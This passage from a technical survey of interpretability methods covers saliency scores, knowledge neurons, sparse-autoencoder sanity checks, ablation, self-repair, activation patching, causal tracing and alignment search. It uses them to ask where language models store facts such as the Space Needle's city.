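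The theorem has several ways out. The plain gradient is not complete, and it does show whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change. If the model is linear, every common method recovers its behaviour, and other strong assumptions about the model or its training could also help. The most reliable way out is to change the feature and run the model. Suppose the output can change by at most L per unit of the feature, and we want to detect an effect of size ε somewhere within a distance δ. Bilodeau and colleagues show that n runs at random points never give a false alarm and find the effect with a probability of at least

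1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. Ten features need an estimated 20,000 runs, roughly, for over 90%.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so the scores might be more reliable on real networks. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and checked whether the scores predicted the effects of small changes. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient and other local methods did much better on some tabular datasets, but they were also near chance on images.

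The search for knowledge neurons partly avoids this problem because it scales one neuron at a time, and so measures a real counterfactual, the effect of ablating that neuron. But the score does not determine what would happen if the neuron's activation doubled or fell by a tenth.

### Knowledge neurons for grammar

*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* found that grammar was about as localized in BERT as facts were, by the same measures, and that its neurons were in the same upper layers. A knowledge-neuron search should give a different kind of result when its target is not a fact. The paper ran the search on the grammar of "this", "that", "these" and "those", and found one neuron for the singular words and another for the plural ones. Across combinations of a determiner and a noun, the plural neuron appeared in every case with "these" or "those", and the singular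 neuron appeared in 93% of cases with "this" and 75% with "that". Neither neuron appeared in cases of the opposite number.

The shortness of such a list is little evidence that the network stores the target compactly, because the search is likely to produce a short list either way. It keeps neurons that score at least 20% of the maximum on at least 70% of the prompts, then raises or lowers the 70% in steps until two to five neurons remain.

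Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words such as "both" and "several" less likely and most singular ones more likely. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which is not grammatically plural ("scattered rioting" is correct) but occurs more often with plural nouns. The neuron therefore seems to respond to which words tend to occur together as well as to a rule of grammar. A neuron found for the Space Needle might likewise reflect how often "Needle" and "Seattle" appear in the same sentence. The paper concludes that MLP blocks store patterns of word use rather than knowledge. Whether that is right depends on what one counts as knowledge, but the experiment does show that the search can also find neurons for things other than facts.

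These interventions also rarely changed the model's answer. In the grammar tests, suppressing the neurons overturned at most 5.2% of correct choices. In earlier tests on two models and two datasets, editing knowledge neurons made the intended change to facts in only 1.66% to 47.86% of cases. Suppose an intervention lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 60% to 40% and raises that of "Portland" from 10% to 20%. The neuron clearly affects these probabilities, but most of what makes the model prefer "Seattle" must lie elsewhere or survive the intervention.

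### When paraphrases pick out different neurons

If a few neurons store a fact, a search for them should find roughly the same ones however the question about the fact is worded. In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen and colleagues measured this with a consistency score, which is the number of neurons the search finds for at least two wordings divided by the number it finds for at least one. If three wordings give the sets {A, B}, {B, C} and {D, E}, only B appears more than once out of five neurons, so the score is 0.2.

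They ran three search methods on three models and used a score threshold to divide facts into consistent and inconsistent. The same 42% of facts were inconsistent under all three methods in GPT-2, 55% in LLaMA2-7b and 77% in LLaMA3-8b. These percentages depend on the threshold, but scores were low on both sides of it. In LLaMA3-8b, even the consistent facts had average scores of only 0.16 to 0.19.

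Chen and colleagues then tried to erase facts from LLaMA3-8b by zeroing the weights of the neurons found for one wording. On a scale where 1 is complete success, erasing inconsistent facts scored 0.34 on that wording and 0.04 on the others. Erasing consistent facts scored 0.30 on the other wordings. Zeroing the neurons for all the wordings together raised the score for inconsistent facts to 0.40 but did far more damage to the model. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose by 105%, and its score on unrelated questions was 0.50, compared with 0.80 for consistent facts.

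They infer that neurons correspond to queries rather than facts, and that attention selects the neurons a given query needs. The searches may instead find neurons that process the wording and miss a store that all the wordings share. The erasure results fit both explanations, since even with a shared store, removing one wording's route to the fact would leave the other routes working. Either way, neurons found with a single prompt are poor evidence for where the model stores the fact.

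### Random baselines for learned directions

Studies of learned directions need controls, as studies of neurons do. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a neuroscience experiment in which researchers showed a dead salmon pictures of people in social situations, and standard brain-scan analysis found regions that seemed to predict social emotions. The paper argues that saliency scores, probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal methods can give plausible explanations of random networks, and that researchers should test each finding against explicit alternatives.

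Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this kind of parameter test to sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on activations from Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and from versions of the same models with random weights. A language model then described what each direction responded to, and they measured how well the description predicted where the direction was active. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model but were further apart in small models.

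Random transformers can score well because they still give a word the same input vector each time it appears, so a direction can respond to one word and be easy to describe. When Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a word a new random vector, the scores fell almost to chance. Trained and random models did differ in the range of tokens their directions responded to. In trained models, this range widened in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in random models it stayed at one or a few tokens.

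Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and randomized parts of the autoencoder instead. In their main comparison, the partly randomized autoencoders scored very close to fully trained ones: 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting concepts with a few directions, and 0.73 against 0.72 on changing one attribute of a subject without disturbing others.

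The strongest "random" baseline could still learn. It started from random directions and let each one move as long as its cosine similarity to the starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. At that limit, a vector of length one has a component of length 0.6 at right angles to its starting direction, which leaves much room for training. With fixed directions, the score for changing attributes was 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for full training, and the share of the activations' variance that one type of autoencoder could reconstruct fell from 0.85 to 0.58. In one comparison, fixed directions matched full training at detecting concepts, with both scoring 0.70. With 73,728 directions to choose from, some will line up with almost any concept by chance.

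Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, so they could check which ones the autoencoders recovered. When some directions were active much more often than others, three of the four autoencoder designs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them the most frequent. The fourth recovered 43%, and 99.9% when all directions were equally common, so the failure is not inevitable. The researchers present the results as a criticism of current evaluations rather than a verdict against sparse autoencoders. A good test score for a claimed "Seattle direction" is therefore informative only to the extent that it beats the score of the best direction from an equally large random dictionary.

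## Ablation and whether a component is needed

Ablation measures how much the output changes without a component's contribution, which many saliency scores only estimate. If GPT-2 XL no longer answers "Seattle" without the MLP block at layer 17, it needed that block, at least for that prompt and that method of removal. Removing a component always means choosing a vector to replace its output, and the choice matters because later layers will process that vector.

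### What to put in the component's place

Four replacements are common:

| Method | Replacement | What the model loses |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | A vector of zeros | Everything the component wrote, including its usual average |
| Mean ablation | The component's average over a reference set of prompts | Whatever varies across the set |
| Resampling ablation | Its value on another prompt from the set, chosen at random | Whatever varies across the set, but the model also receives information about the other prompt |
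| Optimal ablation | The constant that changes the outputs least across the set, found by gradient descent | Whatever varies across the set, with as little other damage as a constant allows |

Mean and resampling ablation preserve any information shared by the whole reference set, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out. This is often useful, because if the set contains landmarks from many cities, an ablated component can still convey that the answer is a city. But if every prompt is a paraphrase of the Space Needle question, the average still contains "Seattle" and the ablation removes almost nothing of interest. Optimal ablation has the same weakness, since the best constant for such a set may well be "Seattle".

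Zero ablation avoids this problem but creates another. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found that it gave noisy results in GPT-2 small, perhaps because later components rely on an earlier component's average output as a fixed offset. For example, a component might output 11 when the city is Seattle and 9 when it is not, and a later neuron might subtract 10, normally leaving 1 or −1. Mean ablation leaves roughly 0, which favours neither answer, but zero ablation leaves −10, far outside the normal range. The damage could affect prompts that have nothing to do with cities. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) warns that zeroing even an irrelevant component can disrupt relevant ones in later layers. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* repeated its main tests with mean ablation because zero is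 an arbitrary value.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates two kinds of harm. Deletion is the loss of information about the prompt. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value, which can make the model treat the prompt as a different one or put the model in a state that no training input produced. All four methods delete the same information about an individual prompt, because none of their replacements depends on it, so any difference in damage between them must come from spoofing. Optimal ablation always does the least damage of the four, because it uses the best constant, and a randomly drawn replacement cannot do better on average.

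Li and Janson compared the methods on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. So nearly nine-tenths of the damage from zero-ablating a typical component came from using zero as the replacement value. A large effect under optimal ablation is therefore better evidence that the model needed the component's information.

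### From a broken behaviour to a storage site

People often reason that if removing a site S destroys a behaviour, S stores the concept behind it. The argument needs three premises:

- The removal did no damage of its own.
- The model lost the concept in particular, and not something that many behaviours need.
- The concept came from the weights of S and did not reach S from elsewhere.

Optimal ablation helps only with the damage. The indirect-object task is a good test of the other two premises. Its answer is a name in the prompt, so if the model needs a component for this task, it cannot be because the component stores the answer.

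Some parts of a model are needed for nearly everything. Wang and colleagues ablated the MLP blocks of GPT-2 small one at a time, and only ablating the first stopped the model from doing the task well. That block probably does early processing that most text requires. Ablating it might also stop the model from placing the Space Needle in Seattle, but that would not show where the model stores the fact.

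Other parts only relay information. Wang and colleagues identified three "name mover" heads that attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output. They checked that the heads copy names in general by applying each head's weights to the vectors for many names. The input name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Testing other landmarks would reveal a general relay like this, but not one that carried only facts about the Space Needle.

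When a network stores two redundant copies of a fact, ablation can rank a component that only relays the fact above the components that store it. Suppose layers 5 and 6 each hold the whole fact and either copy is enough to produce the answer, as in the min(1, a + b) example, while the head at layer 30 only relays the city. Ablating the head removes the answer, but ablating either layer alone does not.

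### Lessons from lesions

Neuroscientists have long drawn similar conclusions from damaged brains, and one of their safeguards is double dissociation. Suppose ablating one site lowers a model's accuracy on landmarks from 90% to 50% but leaves its grammar intact. The landmark task may just be more fragile, so that damage almost anywhere would affect it first. If ablating a second site of the same size impairs grammar but not landmark accuracy, a difference in fragility cannot explain both results.

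Removing a component may impair only one concept even if the component doesn't store that concept. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording simulated an early computer chip running three video games and removed its transistors one at a time. Some removals stopped only one game, such as Donkey Kong. But each transistor performs a simple operation for whatever program is running, and the game is stored in the program's code. Similarly, a neuron needed for only one of fifty landmarks may perform a generic operation that the network happens not to need for the other forty-nine.

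### When removing a component changes nothing

The reverse inference, that a site with no ablation effect does not store the concept, assumes that the rest of the model works as before. This assumption failed when Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers at once. They measured the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names, which are the model's scores for those names before it converts scores into probabilities. The gap fell by only 5% because other heads took over. They selected the eight most influential of these heads as "backup name movers". Four of the eight had already behaved much like name movers before the ablation, and the rest had attended to names in other ways.

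McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this kind of self-repair during factual recall. They used 1,209 prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. They measured each layer's importance in two ways:

- The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer, with all other layers held fixed.
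- The total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer is ablated and later layers can respond.

For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though an ablation can also disrupt later layers. When one attention layer was ablated, a later one often contributed more. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the preferred answer's logit, also lowered it less. At middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so a layer that contributed 1.0 would appear to contribute about 0.3. At layer 23 of 32, the layer's direct effect predicted 92% of the variance in how much later layers compensated. Nearly all the compensation for that layer came from MLP blocks suppressing the answer less, so it did not require a second copy of the fact.

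Wang and colleagues had guessed that backup heads arise from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause. McGrath and colleagues suggest that more important components are more likely to be robust to ablation. If so, ablation tends to underestimate the importance of the components researchers are looking for.

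Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for individual attention heads on ordinary text. They define

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's own contribution, so the model did better without the head.

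Possibly 30% of this repair came from normalization, a step that divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, S, before the model computes its logits. Ablating a head usually makes the stream smaller, which magnifies everything left in it. If S′ is the size after ablating a head in the last layer, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the original logit is 15, the component's direct effect is 0.5, and ablation shrinks the stream by about 2%, so that S/S′ = 1.02, then the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The small change of scale offsets more than half of the loss. Zero-ablating one head of Pythia-160M could even raise the correct token's logit, although the head had been helping.

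Layers also counteract each other without any ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families each layer partly reverses what the previous one wrote, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 between the two outputs. If the two outputs have equal length, the later one cancels about a fifth of the earlier one. The correction grows and shrinks with the earlier layer's output, so ablating a layer tends to remove the correction too. GPT-2 models do not show this pattern, so it cannot explain the backup name movers.

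An ablation with no effect can still refute the claim that a site is the model's only source of a fact. If that claim were true and the ablation deleted everything the site wrote about the fact, no rescaling could restore "Seattle". If the answer survives such an ablation, the model must have another source. The result therefore counts against "only layer 17 stores this" but is very weak evidence against "layer 17 stores a copy".

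Finding the other copies is difficult. Holding later components fixed prevents self-repair, but it measures only the direct effect, and McGrath and colleagues found that early layers have almost none even when ablating them does great damage. Researchers can instead ablate components in groups. Wang and colleagues described a circuit of 26 heads that achieved 87% of the full model's performance. Those heads have more than 67 million subsets, so they searched for ones whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently. They found little with random subsets, but a targeted search found one where the gap was 87% of the model's original logit difference. Their carefully studied circuit had therefore left out parts that the model could use when others were removed.

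### One necessary connection, or many

The effect of ablation can be concentrated in one place for one task and spread out for a very similar task. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) trained a language model to follow a series of moves and write the resulting state after each one. The state included a bit that depended on the order of the moves. At layer 12, they flipped the model's internal value for this bit without changing the written token, and the model usually applied the next move to the flipped value. They then ablated 38 candidate components one at a time to find how the flipped value reached the next prediction.

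The task had two versions, with the same moves but different rules for updating the bit. In one version, cutting a single attention connection at layer 22 removed 94% of the edit's effect. Cutting a matched connection that carried a different part of the state did almost nothing, and restoring the original connection brought back the whole effect. In the other version, the same connection was again the strongest candidate, but cutting it removed only 24% of the effect. Cutting four connections together removed 68.7%, more than the sum of their separate effects, as expected if the connections were partly redundant.

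These controls make the 94% result excellent evidence that the model uses this location, but no evidence that layer 22 stores the state, since the connection was carrying a value that the experimenters had set ten layers earlier. A model can represent a variable compactly and still use it through several routes, so the weaker result does not mean that the model represented the state diffusely. Out of 3,584 dimensions, one direction was enough to edit the bit in the first version, and two were enough in the second.

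A skill can still be removed selectively when it has no separate set of neurons. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) taught small networks two sets of artificial puzzles and tried to keep one skill while deleting the other. They pruned the neurons that mattered least to the first skill, which permanently ablates them. When enough neurons remained for brief retraining to recover the first skill, retraining could often recover part of the second too, depending on the network's random starting weights. They then trained the networks further on the first skill alone, with a penalty that pushed the weights of whole neurons towards zero. After that, they could prune more neurons and could not recover the second skill at any level of pruning.

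The extra training had reorganized the network, so the clean removal is not evidence that the second skill originally had separate neurons. This matters when developers use ablation to delete hazardous knowledge. Michaud and colleagues also pruned Llama-3.2-1B to specialize it in Python code. After moderate retraining, removing random components worked about as well as removing those with the lowest attribution scores. Their pruning method was simple, and a better one might find more structure.

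### Information that is readable but not used

Probes and ablation often disagree because the residual stream keeps information whether or not later layers use it. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) studied how a language model represents a user's expertise when it has to infer this from the conversation. A probe read the expertise best at layer 8, but changing the activations there had no effect on the model's behaviour. The same change had most of its effect past the middle of the network, and its influence began near layer 36, where probes could read little. There was no such delay when the prompt stated the user's expertise.

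If the model simply carried the layer-8 value forward, a change there should have reached layer 36. Perhaps intermediate layers overwrite the value, or later layers recompute the expertise from the conversation, which would be another form of redundancy. Sharma and Le found a similar gap for demographic information. Sparse autoencoders detected it strongly in early layers, but patching, steering and ablation had effects mostly in later ones.

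The concepts a model represents more accurately may not have more influence on its behaviour. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) intervened at every layer for six types of demographic identity and found the clearest effect on behaviour for the type that the model represented least faithfully. This evidence is only suggestive, because no effect passed the strictest correction for testing many layers (the lowest p-value was 0.066).

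The places where a concept can be read are sometimes also the places where the network uses it. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), a study of gender-associated language, probes were most accurate at layer 5, and patching layers 0 to 7 changed the outputs most. But the effect of patching was only about 17% smaller at layer 22 than at the strongest layer, so the agreement only weakly distinguishes the early layers from later ones.

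Shih and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison because they tested the same information in three versions of one model: the original, one trained only on final answers, and one trained to write out every state. A probe could read the current bit perfectly in all three, as expected when the bit is also a written token. When they flipped the bit, only the model trained to write out every state applied the next move to the flipped value, while the other two performed at chance.

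## Activation patching and where information is carried

Ablating a component removes everything it contributed, which may include the city, the kind of answer expected and the fact that the sentence is in English. Activation patching is more selective because the experimenter replaces an activation with its value from a second prompt, chosen to differ from the first only in the information of interest.

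Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the usual procedure. Applied to the Space Needle, it has five steps:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and the same words about the Eiffel Tower.
2. Run the model on the first prompt and save its activations. This is the clean run.
3. Run the model on the second prompt and record the probability of "Seattle". This is the corrupted run.
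4. Run the second prompt again, but overwrite the activation at one site with the saved value and let the later layers compute as usual.
5. Measure how far the probability of "Seattle" has risen, then repeat for other sites.

Patching can only find components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, patching between "The Colosseum is in" and its Italian translation finds where the model represents the language. Patching between "the city of" and "the country of" finds where the model selects which attribute to recall. Neither comparison would reveal components that do the same thing on both prompts, even if the answer depends heavily on them.

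Whole-state patching copies the entire activation at a site and involves no training. Other methods patch only a learned direction within the activation.

### Restoring and inserting

The five steps restore a clean activation in a corrupted run to test whether that activation is sufficient to bring the answer back. An experimenter can also insert a corrupted activation into a clean run to test whether the clean one was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first method denoising and the second noising, although neither requires random noise.

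The two tests disagree in the small examples given earlier. When either of two components is enough, restoring finds both and inserting finds neither, and when both are needed the reverse happens. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) shows that when an output needs two components, an automated greedy search that restores them one at a time also finds at most one of the pair.

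Restoring activations also favours late components, because a late activation already contains the results of earlier work. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. If the corrupted prompt is a pair of random words, restoring the neuron's output brings back "Prize", but restoring the head's output does not, because "Peace" is still missing. Inserting corrupted activations shows that the model needs both components, whereas someone who only restored activations would conclude that only the neuron matters.

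### Causal tracing and the Space Needle

Meng and colleagues used a form of activation patching called causal tracing, which needs only one prompt. They made the corrupted run by adding random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of ordinary token vectors. They then restored clean activations one site at a time and computed

tracing effect = P(answer | noised subject, clean activation restored) − P(answer | noised subject)

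To compare facts, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, divide this by the largest recovery one would expect:

fraction restored = tracing effect ÷ [P(answer | clean subject) − P(answer | noised subject)]

In their example, the probability of "Seattle" after "The Space Needle is in the city of" is 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 when noise is added to the subject. Suppose restoring some MLP outputs at the end of "Needle" raises the noised probability to 0.600 (an invented value). The tracing effect is then 0.600 − 0.001 = 0.599, and the fraction restored is 0.599 ÷ 0.922, or about 65%. Another site further along the same route might restore 90%. Because the fractions need not add up to 100%, restoring 65% does not mean that the site holds 65% of the fact.

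Meng and colleagues averaged the tracing effect over 1,000 factual statements that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. This site was the new finding. They also found strong effects in late layers at the last token of the prompt, but those were unsurprising because the model produces its answer there. Restoring MLP outputs at the subject's last token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. For both figures, they restored about ten neighbouring layers at once, because restoring a single layer's MLP or attention output generally had a negligible effect.

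A further experiment by Meng and colleagues gives better evidence that the MLP blocks contribute to the model's answer. They restored the residual stream at one layer while holding the MLP outputs at that token to their corrupted values. Restoring a low layer then had almost no effect, while restoring a higher layer worked nearly as well as before. Freezing attention instead did not have this effect. So the low layers' state was not enough without the MLP computations that followed. Those computations might look up the city, or they might convert what the lower layers had already looked up into a form that attention can use. The frozen outputs could also have pushed the model towards wrong answers.

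Meng and colleagues based their hypothesis about middle MLP layers on these traces. The popular claim that language models store facts in those layers comes largely from this hypothesis, though earlier work had already described MLP layers as memories.

The average also hides differences between facts. For the fact about who makes Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows" rather than the last word of the name. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. For many of them, patching had its strongest effect outside layers 4 to 9, for example at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

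### How the protocol changes the map

Meng and colleagues found similar traces when they drew the noise from other distributions, as long as there was enough of it, but every version still used noise. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared noise with swapping the subject for a similar one, using 145 pairs of factual prompts and the same GPT-2 XL model. Restoring MLP outputs at the subject's last token gave a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was hardly visible with swapped subjects. The peak was two to five times higher with noise across different numbers of layers restored together.

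One likely reason is that noise removes more information. Replacing the Space Needle with the Eiffel Tower preserves the information that the subject is a landmark in a city, but replacing it with noise may remove that too. The measured effect of restoring an activation then includes the recovery of this general information. The two methods therefore measure different things, and swapping the landmarks comes closer to showing where the model distinguishes Seattle from Paris.

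Zhang and Nanda's main objection is that noise puts the model in states that never occurred in training. They tested this on the name mover heads in the indirect-object task. On clean prompts, these heads gave the right name 0.58 of their attention on average. With noise, they split it between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21, whereas swapping a name kept the normal pattern with the roles reversed. Restoring the heads that direct the name movers recovered the whole gap between the two names' logits after a swap, but only about half of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend swapping tokens wherever a suitable replacement exists. They do not call the results from noise illusory. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, swapping gave the sharper peak, by up to four times.

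The output measure can change the map as well. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects of MLP patches over all layers and divided the total at the subject's last token by the total at its middle tokens:

| Corruption | Effects measured by probability | Effects measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last token matters most in three of the four calculations, by margins that range from large to slight, and the middle tokens matter more in the fourth. Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference, partly because measuring probability can miss components that make the right answer less likely. If corruption has lowered the answer's probability to 0.03, such a component can lower it by at most another 0.03.

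Restoring several neighbouring MLP layers together also gives a higher peak than summing the effects of restoring each layer separately. Zhang and Nanda found that the joint peak was 1.40 times as high for 3 layers, 1.75 times for 5 and 1.59 times for 10. Restoring one layer at a time gave only a weak peak around layer 15.

Some of this inflation can arise even when the layers work independently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Seattle" starts at a probability of 0.01 and restoring each of five layers adds 1 to its logit. Restoring one layer raises the probability to about 0.027, a gain of 0.017, so the five separate gains sum to about 0.08. Restoring all five raises it to 0.60, a gain of 0.59. Zhang and Nanda suggest that the layers may also jointly perform a computation that none can do alone, or that restoring them together may block corrupted information from passing between them.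 In any of these cases, a peak from a ten-layer window is a result about the ten layers together, not about the layer at its centre.

Causal tracing results also depend on the model. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the method on several model families. The strongest effects were in early MLP layers in GPT and LLaMA models, but in early attention layers in Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. However, when they held those attention outputs at their corrupted values, patching still mostly restored the answer. Choe and colleagues concluded that this second test fails to suppress attention properly. A third test, which set the outputs of five layers at a time to zero, again pointed to attention. Redundancy could also explain the disagreement, since attention may be sufficient but not necessary if the information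 can also travel through the MLP blocks.

### Several routes to one fact

Later studies suggest that factual recall does often use more than one route. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", mostly in Pythia-2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion parameters. They found four mechanisms whose contributions add up:

- Some attention heads read the subject and promote its attributes, such as "Italy" and "Rome", even when the prompt asks about something else.
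- Other heads read the relation and promote many countries, whatever the subject is.
- Mixed heads do both.
- MLP blocks promote many answers of the right type.

The model answers "Italy" because both the subject and the relation contribute to that answer, although most of the mechanisms would not produce it alone. A patch that swaps only the subject would miss most of the relation's contribution. Chughtai and colleagues confirmed that patching the top relation heads did not reduce performance on average, because those heads hardly depend on the subject.

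Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the layers that must process a subject before the model can answer. They tested 2,000 facts in each of LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they passed her name through a chosen set of layers and filled the skipped layers with activations from a prompt about Bill Gates. They then searched for the smallest set of layers that still gave "German".

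The sets averaged about six layers in LLaMA and eight in Qwen, counting the initial embedding. On average they ended at layers 4.6 and 8.0, after which the model could answer without processing the name any further. When Hochman and colleagues let the search continue into later layers, for 80.1% of facts in LLaMA and 82.7% in Qwen they found another set that also worked. These later sets ended at layers 13.9 and 18.1 on average. They could share layers with the first sets, so they are not necessarily independent copies of the fact.

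Hochman and colleagues say it is unclear whether models use these later routes when nobody intervenes. But their results show that a model can reach the answer in more than one way, so a single peak on a patching map is poor evidence that the fact has a single location. They also conclude that the fact itself is spread over the weights of several layers. This is possible, but they say a necessary layer may retrieve part of the fact, prepare the subject for retrieval, or put the result into a usable form. Only a layer that retrieves part of the fact has to store anything about Merkel.

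Patching can also fail to show which part of a site matters. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) studied models in which each layer has many MLP blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. In a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, one of the 128 experts in layer 44 accounted for 51.4% of the recovery from restoring that layer's combined expert output at the end of the prompt. In Mixtral, the expert they selected did worse than the other active expert, but the two together did better than other pairs. Lu and colleagues state that these effects do not identify where knowledge is stored.

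### From the route to the weights

A successful patch at site S shows that the activation at S carries information that changes this output for this pair of inputs. Testing more pairs can extend the claim to a class of facts, and testing other sites can show that S matters more than they do. Neither test shows which weights produced the information.

The last vector at the last token of the prompt is the clearest example of a place that carries a fact without storing it. As Meng and colleagues point out, restoring it always restores the original prediction completely, whatever the fact, because the model computes its answer from that vector alone.

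The same problem affects sites in the middle of the network. If layers 5 and 6 hold the fact, as in the earlier example, restoring the residual stream at layer 17 brings the answer back because "Seattle" is already in it. Restoring only the output of layer 17's MLP block may also bring it back, if that block amplifies the "Seattle" vector it receives. Both patches could give the same results if layer 17 held the fact itself.

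*Dynamic Weight Grafting* (Nief, Reber and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument and proposes swapping weights instead. The researchers fine-tuned language models on facts about invented films, then ran the original model with some of its weights replaced by the fine-tuned ones. They could limit the replacement to chosen token positions. This comes close to the comparison that defines a storage site, since one model has learned the fact and the other has not.

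Using the new weights only while processing the first actor's name and the last token of the prompt recovered nearly all of the new model's performance, while using them everywhere else recovered almost none. For some models and sentences, one of the two places was enough. At the last token, the attention weights could come from a model trained on similar sentences without the tested facts, but the MLP weights in the final layers had to come from a model trained on the facts themselves. This result is much better evidence of storage than a patched activation, because it separates the weight changes needed for the task from those needed for the fact. It points to late MLP layers as well as processing at the first actor's name. However, facts added by a short round of extra training may end up in different places from facts learned in the original training.

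Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, applied a similar idea to instruction following. They moved the weights of single attention heads and neurons from an instruction-trained model into its base model, and measured how far this restored an internal direction associated with following the instruction. The likely sources were in shallow layers, while heads in middle layers mainly gathered and routed their output. They call the shallow components candidates, which is appropriate because a transplanted component may work only alongside other weights changed in the same training.

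## Patching a learned direction

Whole-state patching swaps all the information in an activation, not just the city. If the city has its own direction, an experimenter can swap only the city.

Let a be the activation at some site in the Space Needle run, b the activation at the same site in the Eiffel Tower run, and v a direction of length one. The dot product v · a measures how far a extends along v. Swapping only that part gives

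patched b = b + (v · a − v · b) v

The part of the activation perpendicular to v stays as it was in the Eiffel Tower run. One direction is enough for a yes-or-no variable, but cities would probably need several perpendicular directions, with the same swap applied to each.

Even if patching along v changes the answer from "Paris" to "Seattle", the model may not represent the city along v, especially if someone found v by training it to change the answer. If the model does represent the city along v, then v is a location the model uses rather than one where it stores the concept.

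### How training finds a direction

The standard method is distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. A researcher writes a simple algorithm that the network might follow, with an intermediate variable such as "the landmark's city". DAS rotates an activation into new coordinates, replaces some of them with their values from a second prompt, rotates the result back and runs the rest of the model. The algorithm determines what the answer should be after the swap. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation to make that answer more likely, leaving the model's weights unchanged. The share of swaps that produce the expected answer is the interchange intervention accuracy. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a later version that also learns how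 many coordinates to swap.

Geiger and colleagues use a tiny network that computes "p and q" to show why the rotation can matter. Its two neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs "true" if the neurons' sum is above 1.8. The neurons are −0.34 and 0.94 when p = 0 and q = 1, and 0.60 and 1.28 when p = q = 1. Replacing the −0.34 with 0.60 should act like setting p to 1, but the sum is only 1.54 and the output stays "false". After rotating by 20 degrees the other way, the coordinates are p and q, and copying the first coordinate instead gives "true".

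Even a perfect score does not prove that a subspace stores the intended concept. In a language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, DAS found a subspace that matched the variable "the first word entails the second" (as "dog" entails "mammal") with 100% accuracy. Closer analysis showed that the subspace held separate representations of the two words, not the relation between them.

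### A direction that opens an unused route

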